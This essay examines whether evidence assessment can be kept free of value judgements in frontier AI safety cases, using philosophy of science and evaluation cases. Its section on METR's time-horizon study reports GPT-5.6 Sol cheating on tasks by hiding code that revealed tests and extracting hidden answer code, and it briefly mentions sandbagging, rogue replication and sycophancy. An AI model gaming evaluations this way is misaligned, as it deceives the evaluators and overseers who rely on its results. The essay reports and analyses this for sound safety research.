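# Can value judgements be kept separate from evidence assessment in safety cases?

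## Safety cases and the ideal of epistemic purity

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues from evidence that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars. Since about 2024, AI developers and research institutes have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

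A safety case involves two kinds of judgement. One is about what the evidence shows, for instance whether a set of failed tests means that a model lacks some ability. The other is about whether the remaining danger is worth accepting, given what people stand to gain and lose. Some want the first judgement not to depend on the second. Philosophers usually call the general form of this view the value-free ideal, and Elliott reports in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that most philosophers of science now reject it. The dispute has practical consequences for safety cases because a board that reads "the model cannot do this" will probably treat the sentence as a finding of fact. If the assessor's view of how much the launch is worth influenced that sentence, the board has adopted that view without knowing it.

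### What a safety case contains

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In most sectors, assurance had meant following design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the move away from rules to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that the rules gave developers little reason to assess their systems' overall safety. A safety case puts the burden on the developer, because the system counts as unsafe until someone gives a convincing argument that it is safe. The argument has to show that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, which a list of the procedures the developer followed is not enough to do.

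Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch what each might look like for an AI model. In the scope, the developer describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. Their example is an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, which anyone with a free online account can use and which is monitored by an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also includes an expiry condition. The developer leaves a margin for a certain amount of further training and for a year's expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once progress has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

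The objective defines "safe enough". In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. This kind of rule is a risk acceptance criterion, and nobody claims that evidence alone could determine the number.

The top claim of the argument is that the system meets its objective. The developer breaks this down into sub-claims, such as that the model cannot do a particular dangerous thing, until each is small enough to test. The evidence includes evaluation reports, the findings of outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), expert opinion on which abilities would be dangerous, and forecasts of how far users could improve the model after release. For the models of 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketched an "inability argument" that a model is safe because it could not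 cause serious harm even if it tried.

The argument, in the narrow sense, holds these parts together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as a rule that bridges the gap between what people know or assume and the claim under investigation. This rule is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues object to one published AI example in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The omission bears on values because a log of failed attempts does not settle how many failed attempts are enough. Someone has to decide that, and without the bridging step a reader cannot see who did or on what grounds.

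### Who writes it and who relies on it

Buhl and colleagues describe the usual process in three stages. The developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to whoever must decide, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Critics say that safety cases create false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe that they do.

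In established industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the operator retires the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that work on frontier AI has mostly dropped this practice and treats the safety case as a justification for release, which the developer assembles once the model exists. They compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and only partly because test planes did not crash. The complaint seems fair, and it matters here because a safety case begun after the model is built leaves out many earlier choices in which somebody weighed safety against cost or speed.

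Customers may need safety cases too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, that builds robots to work beside people and wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. RobotCorp's own safety case would need a "component" case for the agent, supplied by the agent's developer. Barrett and colleagues find that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available.

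Developers have started to move towards safety cases, at least for their own use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks.) OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

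### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a developer wants to release a model to the public. One sub-claim in the developer's safety case is that the model cannot take over a water utility's pumps without human help. Testers give the model 300 trials on a simulated utility, and it never succeeds.

Those 300 trials share the same prompts, tools and testers. If the set-up is bad at elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do, it can miss an ability in every trial. Suppose that, if the model had the ability, there would be a 0.2 chance that all 300 trials would miss it. Suppose also that a model without the ability would never succeed by luck.

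Two assessors read the same test report and accept the same 0.2. Before testing, one put the chance that the model had the ability at 10% and the other at 40%. The company's board must then decide whether to release the model.

### What the ideal permits and what it rules out

Whether the assessors can do their part without using considerations that belong to the board's depends on which considerations count as evidential. Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values from contextual ones. An epistemic value is a quality that people take to indicate truth or understanding. The best-known list comes from Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Contextual values are moral, political, social or commercial, such as public safety, fairness, national advantage or a company's revenue.

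The distinction between epistemic and other values grew out of a dispute that Douglas recounts in *Values in Science*. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make ethical judgements to decide how much evidence is enough, since this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists' "canons of inference" are sufficient for deciding this. These canons included simplicity, scope and explanatory power, which later writers called epistemic values. Douglas remarks that "value-free" was therefore never quite the right label, because the ideal allows many values as long as they are epistemic. She also reports doubts about whether anyone can draw the line cleanly. Helen Longino has argued that Kuhn's list of epistemic values was arbitrary and that novelty, for instance, belongs on the list as much as consistency does.

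Biddle (2013), in *State of the field*, states the ideal most exactly and renames it the ideal of epistemic purity. Under this ideal, scientists must keep moral and political considerations out of their appraisal of theories, models and hypotheses, but may let such considerations guide which problems they take up, what limits they place on experiments, and how they apply the results.

The ideal therefore leaves much of the invented example unaffected. The developer may test for control of water pumps rather than skill at chess because of the harm at stake, and may refuse on moral grounds to run the trials on a real utility. The board may weigh lives against revenue when it decides on release. The ideal applies only when an assessor infers from 300 failures that "the model cannot do this", an inference that may draw only on logic, evidence and epistemic values. The gap between 10% and 40%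 does not in itself breach the ideal. Having seen similar models surprise their testers would count as evidence for the more worried assessor's estimate, but simply disliking the company would not.

Biddle splits the ideal into a factual claim and a norm. The factual claim is that scientific methods, properly applied, always screen out everything that does not belong in the appraisal. The norm is that scientists ought to apply the methods properly and so screen it all out. The norm depends on the factual claim, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. This makes the ideal much stronger than the advice to follow the evidence as far as it leads and to keep other influences small. Biddle notes that almost all critics of the ideal accept that advice. They deny that proper method always removes those influences entirely, especially where the evidence now available does not single out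 one hypothesis.

Biddle prefers "purity" to "value freedom" because values are not the only things that can improperly influence an appraisal. He borrows an example from Wesley Salmon, who worried about a scientist rating a hypothesis as improbable because of a hangover or a fight with a lover. Everyone agrees that a hangover should not affect the appraisal, but it is not a value. Biddle uses the wider term "contextual factor" for anything outside logic, evidence and epistemic values that influences an appraisal. He finds more examples in a 1913 essay by Otto Neurath, who described people closing the gap between what they know and what they decide by drawing lots, following tradition, or dithering until they are exhausted. An appraisal can therefore be free of moral and political values and still be impure. Suppose an assessor accepts the 300 trials because the company needs the revenue,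 which is a contextual value. The board would be no better off if the assessor accepted them because it was late and the report was 400 pages long, even though those contextual factors are not values.

Biddle's formulation is one of several, and Elliott shows that they differ in which values they exclude, what they exclude those values from, and what sort of ideal they set. These differences can decide whether a real assessment meets the ideal. Suppose that an assessor takes the standard of proof from a regulator's rulebook, and that the regulator chose it out of concern for public health. On the common reading, a social value has entered the appraisal, so the ideal has not been met. Elliott finds another reading in Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, on which the ideal forbids only the scientist's own values and the assessor has done nothing wrong. Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga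 restrict the ideal to the act of inference, so a word like "dangerous" can have moral content without violating it. They also defend the ideal as something to pursue, while granting that no scientist will fully achieve it. An argument that purity is unattainable would therefore defeat Biddle's version but not theirs.

### Separation in reasoning, in the record and of roles

People who want to keep evidence and values apart in a safety case may want any of three things. Separation in reasoning means that assessors judge the evidence without drawing on contextual values. Separation in the record means that the judgement about evidence and the judgement about release appear in different places in the document. Separation of roles means that different people make the two judgements. An organisation can have any one of these without the other two.

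The head of a small company might test the model alone, conclude from the trials that it lacks the ability, then consider the market and write "approved" on a sheet of paper. Neither the roles nor the record would separate the evidence assessment from the value judgement, but the reasoning still might. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell, whose view Biddle discusses, holds that a scientist who also advises a government has two sets of obligations and can keep them apart. If Mitchell is right, the head of the company can also keep the two judgements apart.

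Suppose the same person writes a proper report, with one chapter headed "Findings" and another headed "Decision". Under "Findings", they write that 300 failures are enough to show inability, but they would have asked for 3,000 if the launch were a year away instead of a week. The launch date has influenced a finding even though the report has separate chapters. The method of Barrett and colleagues divides the material much more carefully on paper. It lists what a decision-maker must understand, with the safety justification (claims, argument and evidence) under one heading and the decision and its context under another. This makes a misplaced judgement easier to find, but it cannot stop an author from misplacing one.

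Roles can also be separated without separating value judgements from evidence. For example, an outside laboratory might test a model, and its assessor might consider both the harm from a mistake and the good the model could do, then tell the board only that it is "safe to release". The assessor and the board belong to different organisations, but the board still can't tell which parts of the verdict rest on evidence and which on the assessor's values.

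An auditor can check separation in the record by reading it, and separation in roles by asking who signed what. Separation in reasoning is much harder to check, since an assessor may not know why 300 trials felt like enough. This may be partly why organisations that want the evidence judged on its merits add new documents and new reviewers. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs include both. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, a member of another team must write a dissent to each safety case, with an independent estimate of the risk, and each of the senior leaders who then review the case can veto the run. The roles are only partly separated, however. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the research heads in charge of a training run are responsible for its safety case, and research heads are also among the reviewers who can stop it.

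## Choosing what to test and how to count the results

An assessor may read that a model failed 300 times to take over a simulated water utility. That result depends on many earlier choices. Somebody decided that attacks on the water supply were worth testing for, imagined who might carry them out and with what tools, set the testers' budget, and told them how to score doubtful runs and when to stop. Defenders of epistemic purity say these choices are not part of appraising hypotheses, so values may freely influence them. This is plausible for some of the choices, but others largely determine what the assessor will conclude.

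### Harms, users and settings

No developer can test for every harm, so a safety case has to leave most of them out. Evidence helps a little in choosing which to include. Records of past attacks show which targets attackers choose, and results from earlier models show which dangerous abilities may appear soon. But evidence cannot show how bad a harm must be before it belongs in a safety case.

Feakins and colleagues make this point against the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far. They criticise the framework of Joshua Clymer and colleagues, which counts only catastrophic harm, on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But the same kind of fault can cause small or catastrophic harm. In goal misspecification, for example, developers train a model towards a goal that differs from the one they intended. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this becomes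 a hazard only when the damage could run to billions, or when somebody could foresee a certain number of deaths, or only in a superintelligent model that is scheming against its makers. Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, could do psychological harm without coming near any such threshold. Established safety fields increasingly count some psychological harm alongside physical and environmental harm.

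A high threshold suits developers, who then have fewer tests to pay for and fewer claims to defend. It also suits people who worry mainly about catastrophe, because it keeps scarce testers working on catastrophic risks. It disadvantages the users who would suffer the lesser harms. Feakins and colleagues ask who decides the threshold but leave the question open. In their worked example, the top claim is again that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They drew the example from earlier sketches, so they may have kept this claim only for convenience.

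Their complaint about safety cases that begin only at release also concerns scope. Clymer and colleagues restrict theirs to a "deployment window", a particular period of use. A safety case that began earlier could make the developer justify the training data, from which a model learns about chemical and biological weapons, while the data was still easy to change.

The assumed users and setting matter as much as the harms. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through an invented safety case for an insulin pump. Its top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", meaning use as the user's guide describes. Evidence can show how often patients depart from the guide, but not whether the manufacturer should be responsible for those who do, and the manufacturer gains from a definition that leaves them out. Hawkins notes that people may use the pump in other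 ways, so he also requires the operators to show that they train users and that independent auditors check how the pumps are used. The developer of a public AI model cannot rely on such training and checks with millions of anonymous users. If it claimed only that the model was safe in ordinary use, the claim would not cover the people who might attack a water utility.

### Tests, effort and time

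Once the developer has fixed the claim, it can choose tests in something like a purely evidential way, by picking those whose results would differ most depending on whether the claim is true. In practice, the effort each test requires competes with this criterion. A simulated utility in which a program checks whether the pumps have stopped is much easier to build than a test of whether a model could talk a tired engineer into stopping them.

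The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that evaluators' reliance on tasks a machine can mark has biased benchmarks towards clear-cut work. He thinks charts of AI progress therefore badly overstate what models can do in real jobs. Work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gives this some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the new evaluations that models designed useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For a claim about automating research, then, using only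 tasks a machine can mark would probably make models look more dangerous than they are. For the water utility, it could make them look less dangerous, because a simulation with no engineer in it can't test whether the model would deceive one.

Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because testers nearly always learn more by putting in more effort. In the invented example, another 300 trials with the same prompts and tools would hardly reduce the 0.2 chance of missing a real ability. Suppose instead that the developer hires a second team with its own prompts and tools, and that this team has an independent 0.2 chance of missing the ability. The chance that both teams miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. A third such team would reduce it to 0.008. The second team lowers the chance of a miss by 16 percentage points and the third by only about 3, for roughly the same fee. Where to stop depends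 on the fee and on how bad it would be to miss the ability, so these figures alone can't settle it. The developer also has an incentive to stop early, because the less it spends on elicitation, the more likely the model is to look harmless.

A deadline can stop the testing too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four business days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before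 a release.

A purely evidential rule would be to stop testing when further tests were very unlikely to change the conclusion, and a launch date has no connection with that point. The developer gains from stopping early, and evaluators are badly placed to refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR takes no payment from them but has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR may also skip some releases entirely because of its limited capacity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

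### Three results from the same runs

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR faced this decision in June 2026 when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

To find a model's time horizon, METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of software tasks, mostly by timing them. The model attempts the same tasks, and analysts fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A safety argument can use this number as a premise. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It cited this figure when it judged the model a low-risk step forward with respect to the dangers of automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control.

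GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for this to work. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

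| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved these tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are typical of the rest |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Getting the answer by cheating shows the same ability as working it out |

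Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* illustrates the range of figures. At the lowest figure, the model is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

As the last column suggests, the scoring choice depends partly on what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat, a factual question that nobody has observed the answer to. Leaving out the runs in which it cheated probably makes the remaining runs unrepresentative, since METR found that this removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Better evidence could settle much of the question without a value judgement, though collecting it would take time and money. METR could fix the bugs and rerun the tasks, or change the instructions, since it believes that their exact wording affects how often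 models cheat.

How to score a stolen answer also depends on what the measure is for. A customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should score it as a failure. A security team that wants to know what the model could do to a computer network should not, because digging out hidden source code is the kind of skill the team is worried about. Someone who wants to know how far to trust the model will treat the cheating itself as the result. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has built a benchmark called CheatBench for this last purpose. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives scores ranging from an 11% probability of cheating for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. The same run can therefore deserve different scores in different tests, and the ideal of epistemic purity allows people to choose between the tests based on their values.

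If the purpose is fixed but nobody has rerun the tasks and the board still wants a single number, choosing that number still requires a value judgement. Reporting 11.3 hours risks wrongly reassuring the board, while reporting 270 risks holding back a harmless model. Choosing between them means choosing which mistake to risk, much as Douglas found when she studied how toxicologists classified ambiguous tissue slides in dioxin research. Commercial interest does not always favour the low figure, since a company might prefer to show 11.3 hours to a regulator and 270 to a customer.

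The scoring choice therefore involves a question of purpose, a value judgement and a factual question. METR avoided the value judgement by publishing all three figures and calling none of them robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but the conclusion then depends partly on evidence that outsiders are less able to check. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

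### Values in inherited measures

METR's usual rule, which predates GPT-5.6 Sol, is to count cheating as failure. When models seldom cheated, the rule can't have made much difference to the results, but for GPT-5.6 Sol the choice of rule changed the estimated time horizon by a factor of more than twenty. An assessor who reads a time horizon in a safety case may never learn that it depends on such a rule.

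Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, explains how values can enter an assessment without the assessor holding them. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Whoever states a fact has to trade the chance of being right against the risk of being wrong. Magnus offers cases where this trade-off can't reflect the scientist's own values, though philosophers have often treated it that way. A student may call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05 because that is what the course taught, without knowing what trade-off the threshold involves. A physicist may order a Geiger counter from a catalogue without being able to say why its designers built it as they did. In such cases the trade-off reflects the values of a scientific community or of people long gone, which Magnus calls "value inertia", a term borrowed from Per Wikman-Svahn.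 Sometimes the trade-off reflects nobody's values, as when an engineer in a hurry ships whatever works and others adopt it as the standard.

Assessors therefore can't keep value judgements out of a safety case just by examining their own motives honestly. An assessor who finds no thought of revenue or public safety among their motives could still pass on a value judgement that somebody else built into the benchmark.

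The 50% success threshold in METR's time-horizon measure, for example, suits a question about typical performance, and METR's 80% version suits people who need reliable work. Neither suits a question about an attacker who can keep trying. If a model has a 3% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The attacker could therefore be likely to succeed at a task far beyond the model's 50% horizon. An assessor who uses that horizon in an argument about attacks is relying on a threshold that somebody chose for another purpose.

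Measuring difficulty in human hours is another convention. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for the AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A board that treated them as equal progress would be misled, even if every run had been scored perfectly.

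The human times themselves depend on a scoring choice. METR averages the times of people who finished a task and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an informal reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), took the failures into account, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, though the data could not be used to test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If this is right, ignoring failures has little effect on an argument about how fast models are improving, but it matters much more to an argument that a model falls just below some limit.

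Magnus asks that institutions be able to revisit their practices when values or circumstances change. A model that cheats as much as GPT-5.6 Sol seems a clear case of changed circumstances. Magnus does not want scientists to reopen every convention, though. An institution that constantly did so would get nothing done, and a standard instrument is useful because people can rely on it without rebuilding it.

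### Looking for evidence against the claim

Even with good measures, a team that wants to launch may gather only evidence that supports launching. This confirmation bias can remain when the inference is careful, because the assessor has no results from tests that nobody ran. Hawkins's main example is the safety case for a British Nimrod military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Its writers had assumed that the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork.

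Hawkins's remedy is to treat each claim as a question to investigate. The developers propose a way to break a claim into sub-claims, then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. They move to the next level only after responding to the defeaters they find. They can respond by showing that a defeater is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence in the doubtful item, requiring evidence from the people who will operate the system, or arranging to monitor for problems.

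In the insulin pump example, the developers start with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. When they look for defeaters, they find that the materials in earlier pumps caused allergic reactions. They add this hazard to the list, write a claim about it, and begin to ask what else they have missed. Hawkins wants them to record even the defeaters they answer, so that readers can see that someone looked for them. People who did not write the safety case then review it.

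A team that used this method on the water utility would have to write down that all 300 trials shared the same prompts and tools, and then either hire a second team or explain why not. That would be a real improvement. But Hawkins also tells developers to be "reasonable and proportionate" and to concentrate on significant defeaters. This is sensible advice, though it lets people who may want the launch decide what is significant. He has shown the method only on a simplified pump, and says it still needs to be tried on more complex systems. The method makes it harder to overlook unwelcome evidence by accident, but it would do less to stop a team from ignoring that evidence on purpose.

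### Whether these choices fall outside appraisal

A defender of epistemic purity can accept nearly all of this. Values guide what people test, the defender may reply, but the ideal concerns only what they conclude from the results. DiMarco and Khalifa's *Inquiry Tickets* gives the most careful version of this reply. Suppose the available evidence supports two hypotheses equally. A moral or political value may give scientists a reason to pursue a certain question, and so serve as a ticket to the inquiry. If the answer then favours one hypothesis, the evidence alone is the reason to believe it.

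Their example is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. He placed a dummy male near two nests at intervals. Before the eggs appeared, the resident males attacked both the dummy and their own mates, but afterwards they did not attack their mates. Barash concluded that they were guarding against raising another male's young. Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that politics motivated much work of this kind, pointed out that the birds might just have grown used to the dummy. Other researchers then did a larger study and found that the males' response did not depend on the stage of nesting, which counted against Barash's explanation regardless of anyone's politics.

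The reply works well when the developer discloses the choices and narrows the claim to match. Suppose the safety case for the water utility claims only that the model never took control of this simulation in 300 trials, with these prompts and tools, when testers scored any use of a flaw in the simulator as a failure. An assessor who would have chosen different harms, tools and scoring can still accept that claim. The claim is equally well supported whether the company picked water pumps out of concern for the public or out of fear of lawsuits.

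The separation fails when choices about what to test and how to count bias the result but the claim stays broad. In a variant of the invented example, the model reached the pumps in six of the 300 trials through a flaw in the simulator, and the testers scored all six as failed attempts. The narrow claim is still true. The broad claim, that the model cannot take over a water utility's pumps without human help, now depends on whether real utilities have similar flaws, which no scoring rule can settle. If the assessor accepts the broad claim anyway, they are relying on a decision about how to count instead of evidence. Disclosing the rule in a footnote helps a careful reader, but the broad claim is still too strong. The same problem arises if the developer pays only for tests that the model is likely to pass. The assessor may weigh each result impartially and still reach a conclusion that different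 tests would have overturned.

Developers should often narrow their claims, and the defender can insist that they always do. The board still has to decide whether to release the model into the real world, so someone has to go from the narrow claim to one about real utilities. That step is an appraisal of a hypothesis, so the ideal applies to it. Applying DiMarco and Khalifa's account also takes time, because the answer that breaks the tie comes only after the inquiry. METR still had three different horizons when it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a board with a launch date may have to act on such a report before anyone has repeated the runs.

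## Conclusions that the evidence does not settle

The 300 failed trials in the invented example favour the view that the model cannot take over a water utility's pumps. Given the 0.2 chance that the trials would miss a real ability, the result is five times as likely if the ability is absent as if it is present. But the model may still have it, and the assessor has to report before anyone can run more tests. Logic and evidence do not single out one hypothesis, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. Critics of epistemic purity argue that if an assessor accepts one anyway, something other than logic and evidence must have influenced the choice.

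### How long a question stays open

Biddle reports that Philip Kitcher, who defends a version of the ideal, distinguishes three claims about underdetermination. Transient underdetermination means that logic and the evidence available now do not settle the choice between some theories. Permanent underdetermination means that some choices would stay open even with all the evidence scientists will ever have. Global underdetermination is the claim that every theory is permanently underdetermined.

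The question about the water pumps is transiently underdetermined, because a second team of testers might well settle it. If the developer had deleted the model after the trials and kept no copy, we would probably never know whether it had the ability. Even that case would not establish the global claim, which implies that every question about every model is permanently open.

Kitcher thinks that only the global claim threatens the ideal, and he calls transient underdetermination "familiar and unthreatening". Biddle objects that he gives no argument for this. Kitcher's view makes sense if the question is where science will end up, since the influence of anyone's values may disappear as evidence accumulates. But people act on what scientists accept today, and Brown (2013), in *Values in Science beyond Underdetermination and Inductive Risk*, sides with Biddle for this reason. Safety cases illustrate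 their concern well. A developer writes one for a decision with a date, so evidence that arrives ten years later can't help the board make it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues would expire after about a year of progress.

### Background assumptions

Underdetermination also arises because nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. Suppose the model did stop the simulated pumps once. The assessor could conclude that the model has the ability, that the simulator was faulty, or that the scoring software made a mistake. Brown calls this holist underdetermination, because the result bears on a whole set of beliefs and does not show which of them to give up. He contrasts it with cases in which two rival hypotheses fit the evidence equally well.

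Helen Longino built an influential argument against purity on the basis that data do not by themselves determine what they are evidence for. Brown reports that Longino calls this a "semantic gap" between a theory and the observations that people offer in its support. The log of the 300 trials describes prompts, outputs and a simulator, while the claim in the safety case is about real pumps. An assessor needs background assumptions to connect the two. The log is good evidence of inability if the assessor assumes that models do their best in tests, but much weaker evidence if they assume that models sometimes hold back.

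Contextual values can enter through these assumptions. An assessor who is keen on the launch may think it so obvious that models do their best in tests that they don't check, and may sincerely believe that they have considered only the evidence. But values do not necessarily influence every assumption that they could influence, and people can test many background assumptions, for instance by comparing the simulator with a real utility. Longino's argument is strongest when the conclusion depends on an assumption that nobody can check in time.

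### Biddle's argument and the dioxin studies

Biddle sets out an argument against the ideal that needs only transient underdetermination:

1. In many areas of current research, logic and the available evidence do not settle which hypothesis to accept.
2. In many of these areas, especially where the research guides public policy, people must evaluate hypotheses before all the evidence is in, because delay could itself cost lives or damage the environment.
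3. When they do so, contextual factors inevitably fill the gap between the evidence and the choice of hypothesis.
4. The ideal of epistemic purity therefore fails in these cases.

The first premise is hard to deny for frontier AI, given that METR could not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270. The second is less secure than it looks, because even if a board has to decide on a release by Friday, an assessor doesn't necessarily have to accept a hypothesis by then. The word "inevitably" in the third premise also needs defending.

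Biddle's main illustration concerns dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals whose regulation Douglas examined in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). A 1978 study was central to that regulation. As Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin and a fourth group none. After two years they killed the rats and classified slides of their liver tissue as showing a benign tumour, a malignant tumour or neither. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of scientists re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how much liver cancer the rats had. Biddle adds that members of the same group sometimes could not agree about a slide and decided by majority vote.

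The disagreement therefore affected what most readers of a report would take to be raw data. Counting doubtful slides as tumours may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy may leave people exposed. Douglas argues that scientists have to consider which mistake is worse, and so weigh health against economic costs. She points out that an industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent and contributed to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

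The different readings of the slides show that something besides the tissue affected the results, but they do not show that moral or commercial values did. The sponsored reading suited its sponsors, which suggests that such values played a part. But competent pathologists with different training might also have disagreed about what a tumour looks like, without any thought of regulation.

Regulators also had to estimate the effects of low doses from experiments with high ones. Under the "threshold model", a chemical is completely safe below a certain dose, while under the "no-threshold model", any dose carries some risk. Toxicologists assumed a threshold for much of the twentieth century. Biddle describes how cancer researchers undermined this assumption for radiation in the 1960s, when they found that even a tiny amount can cause a mutation that leads to cancer.

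Researchers could not easily decide between the models for dioxin by experiment. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a high dose gives 20% of rats a tumour and that people are exposed to a thousandth of that dose. If the risk is proportional to the dose, it is 0.02% at the low dose, or 200 cases in every million people. If there is a threshold above the low dose, there are no cases. Suppose that researchers then give the low dose to 50 rats. Even without a threshold, the chance that none of them gets a tumour from it is 0.9998⁵⁰, or about 99%, so the result would almost certainly be the same under either model.

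Which model seems more plausible therefore depends on background assumptions, such as what dioxin does inside a cell. Douglas thinks scientists should choose these assumptions partly by considering which errors each set makes more likely and how serious those errors would be. For dioxin, this led her to favour the no-threshold model. On Biddle's summary, many people would fall ill and die if scientists wrongly adopted the threshold model, while wrongly adopting the no-threshold model would at worst reduce corporate profits slightly. This comparison seems to overlook the money that unnecessary regulation can cost workers and customers, although including it may not change the result. A larger difficulty is that such a difference in harms gives regulators a good reason to act as if there were no threshold, but less clearly gives anyone a reason to believe that there is none.

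### Mitchell's reply

Sandra Mitchell presses this difficulty by accusing Douglas, as Biddle reports, of a "conflation of the domains of belief and action". A regulator may treat every dose of dioxin as dangerous for the sake of public health, while scientists decide what to believe on other grounds. Similarly, the board in the invented example could act as if the model can attack the pumps without the assessor having to assert that it can. Mitchell thinks scientists must keep belief and action separate because otherwise nothing would protect science from distortion by whichever political interests prevail.

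Mitchell still has to explain how scientists can reach a conclusion when the evidence does not establish which hypothesis is true. She distinguishes the truth of a claim from its warranted acceptability, and says scientists can accept the hypothesis that does best by epistemic values, among which she includes the ability to solve problems. She concedes that they may interpret or rank these values differently and so accept different hypotheses. But two toxicologists can disagree about the importance of simplicity without thinking about politics.

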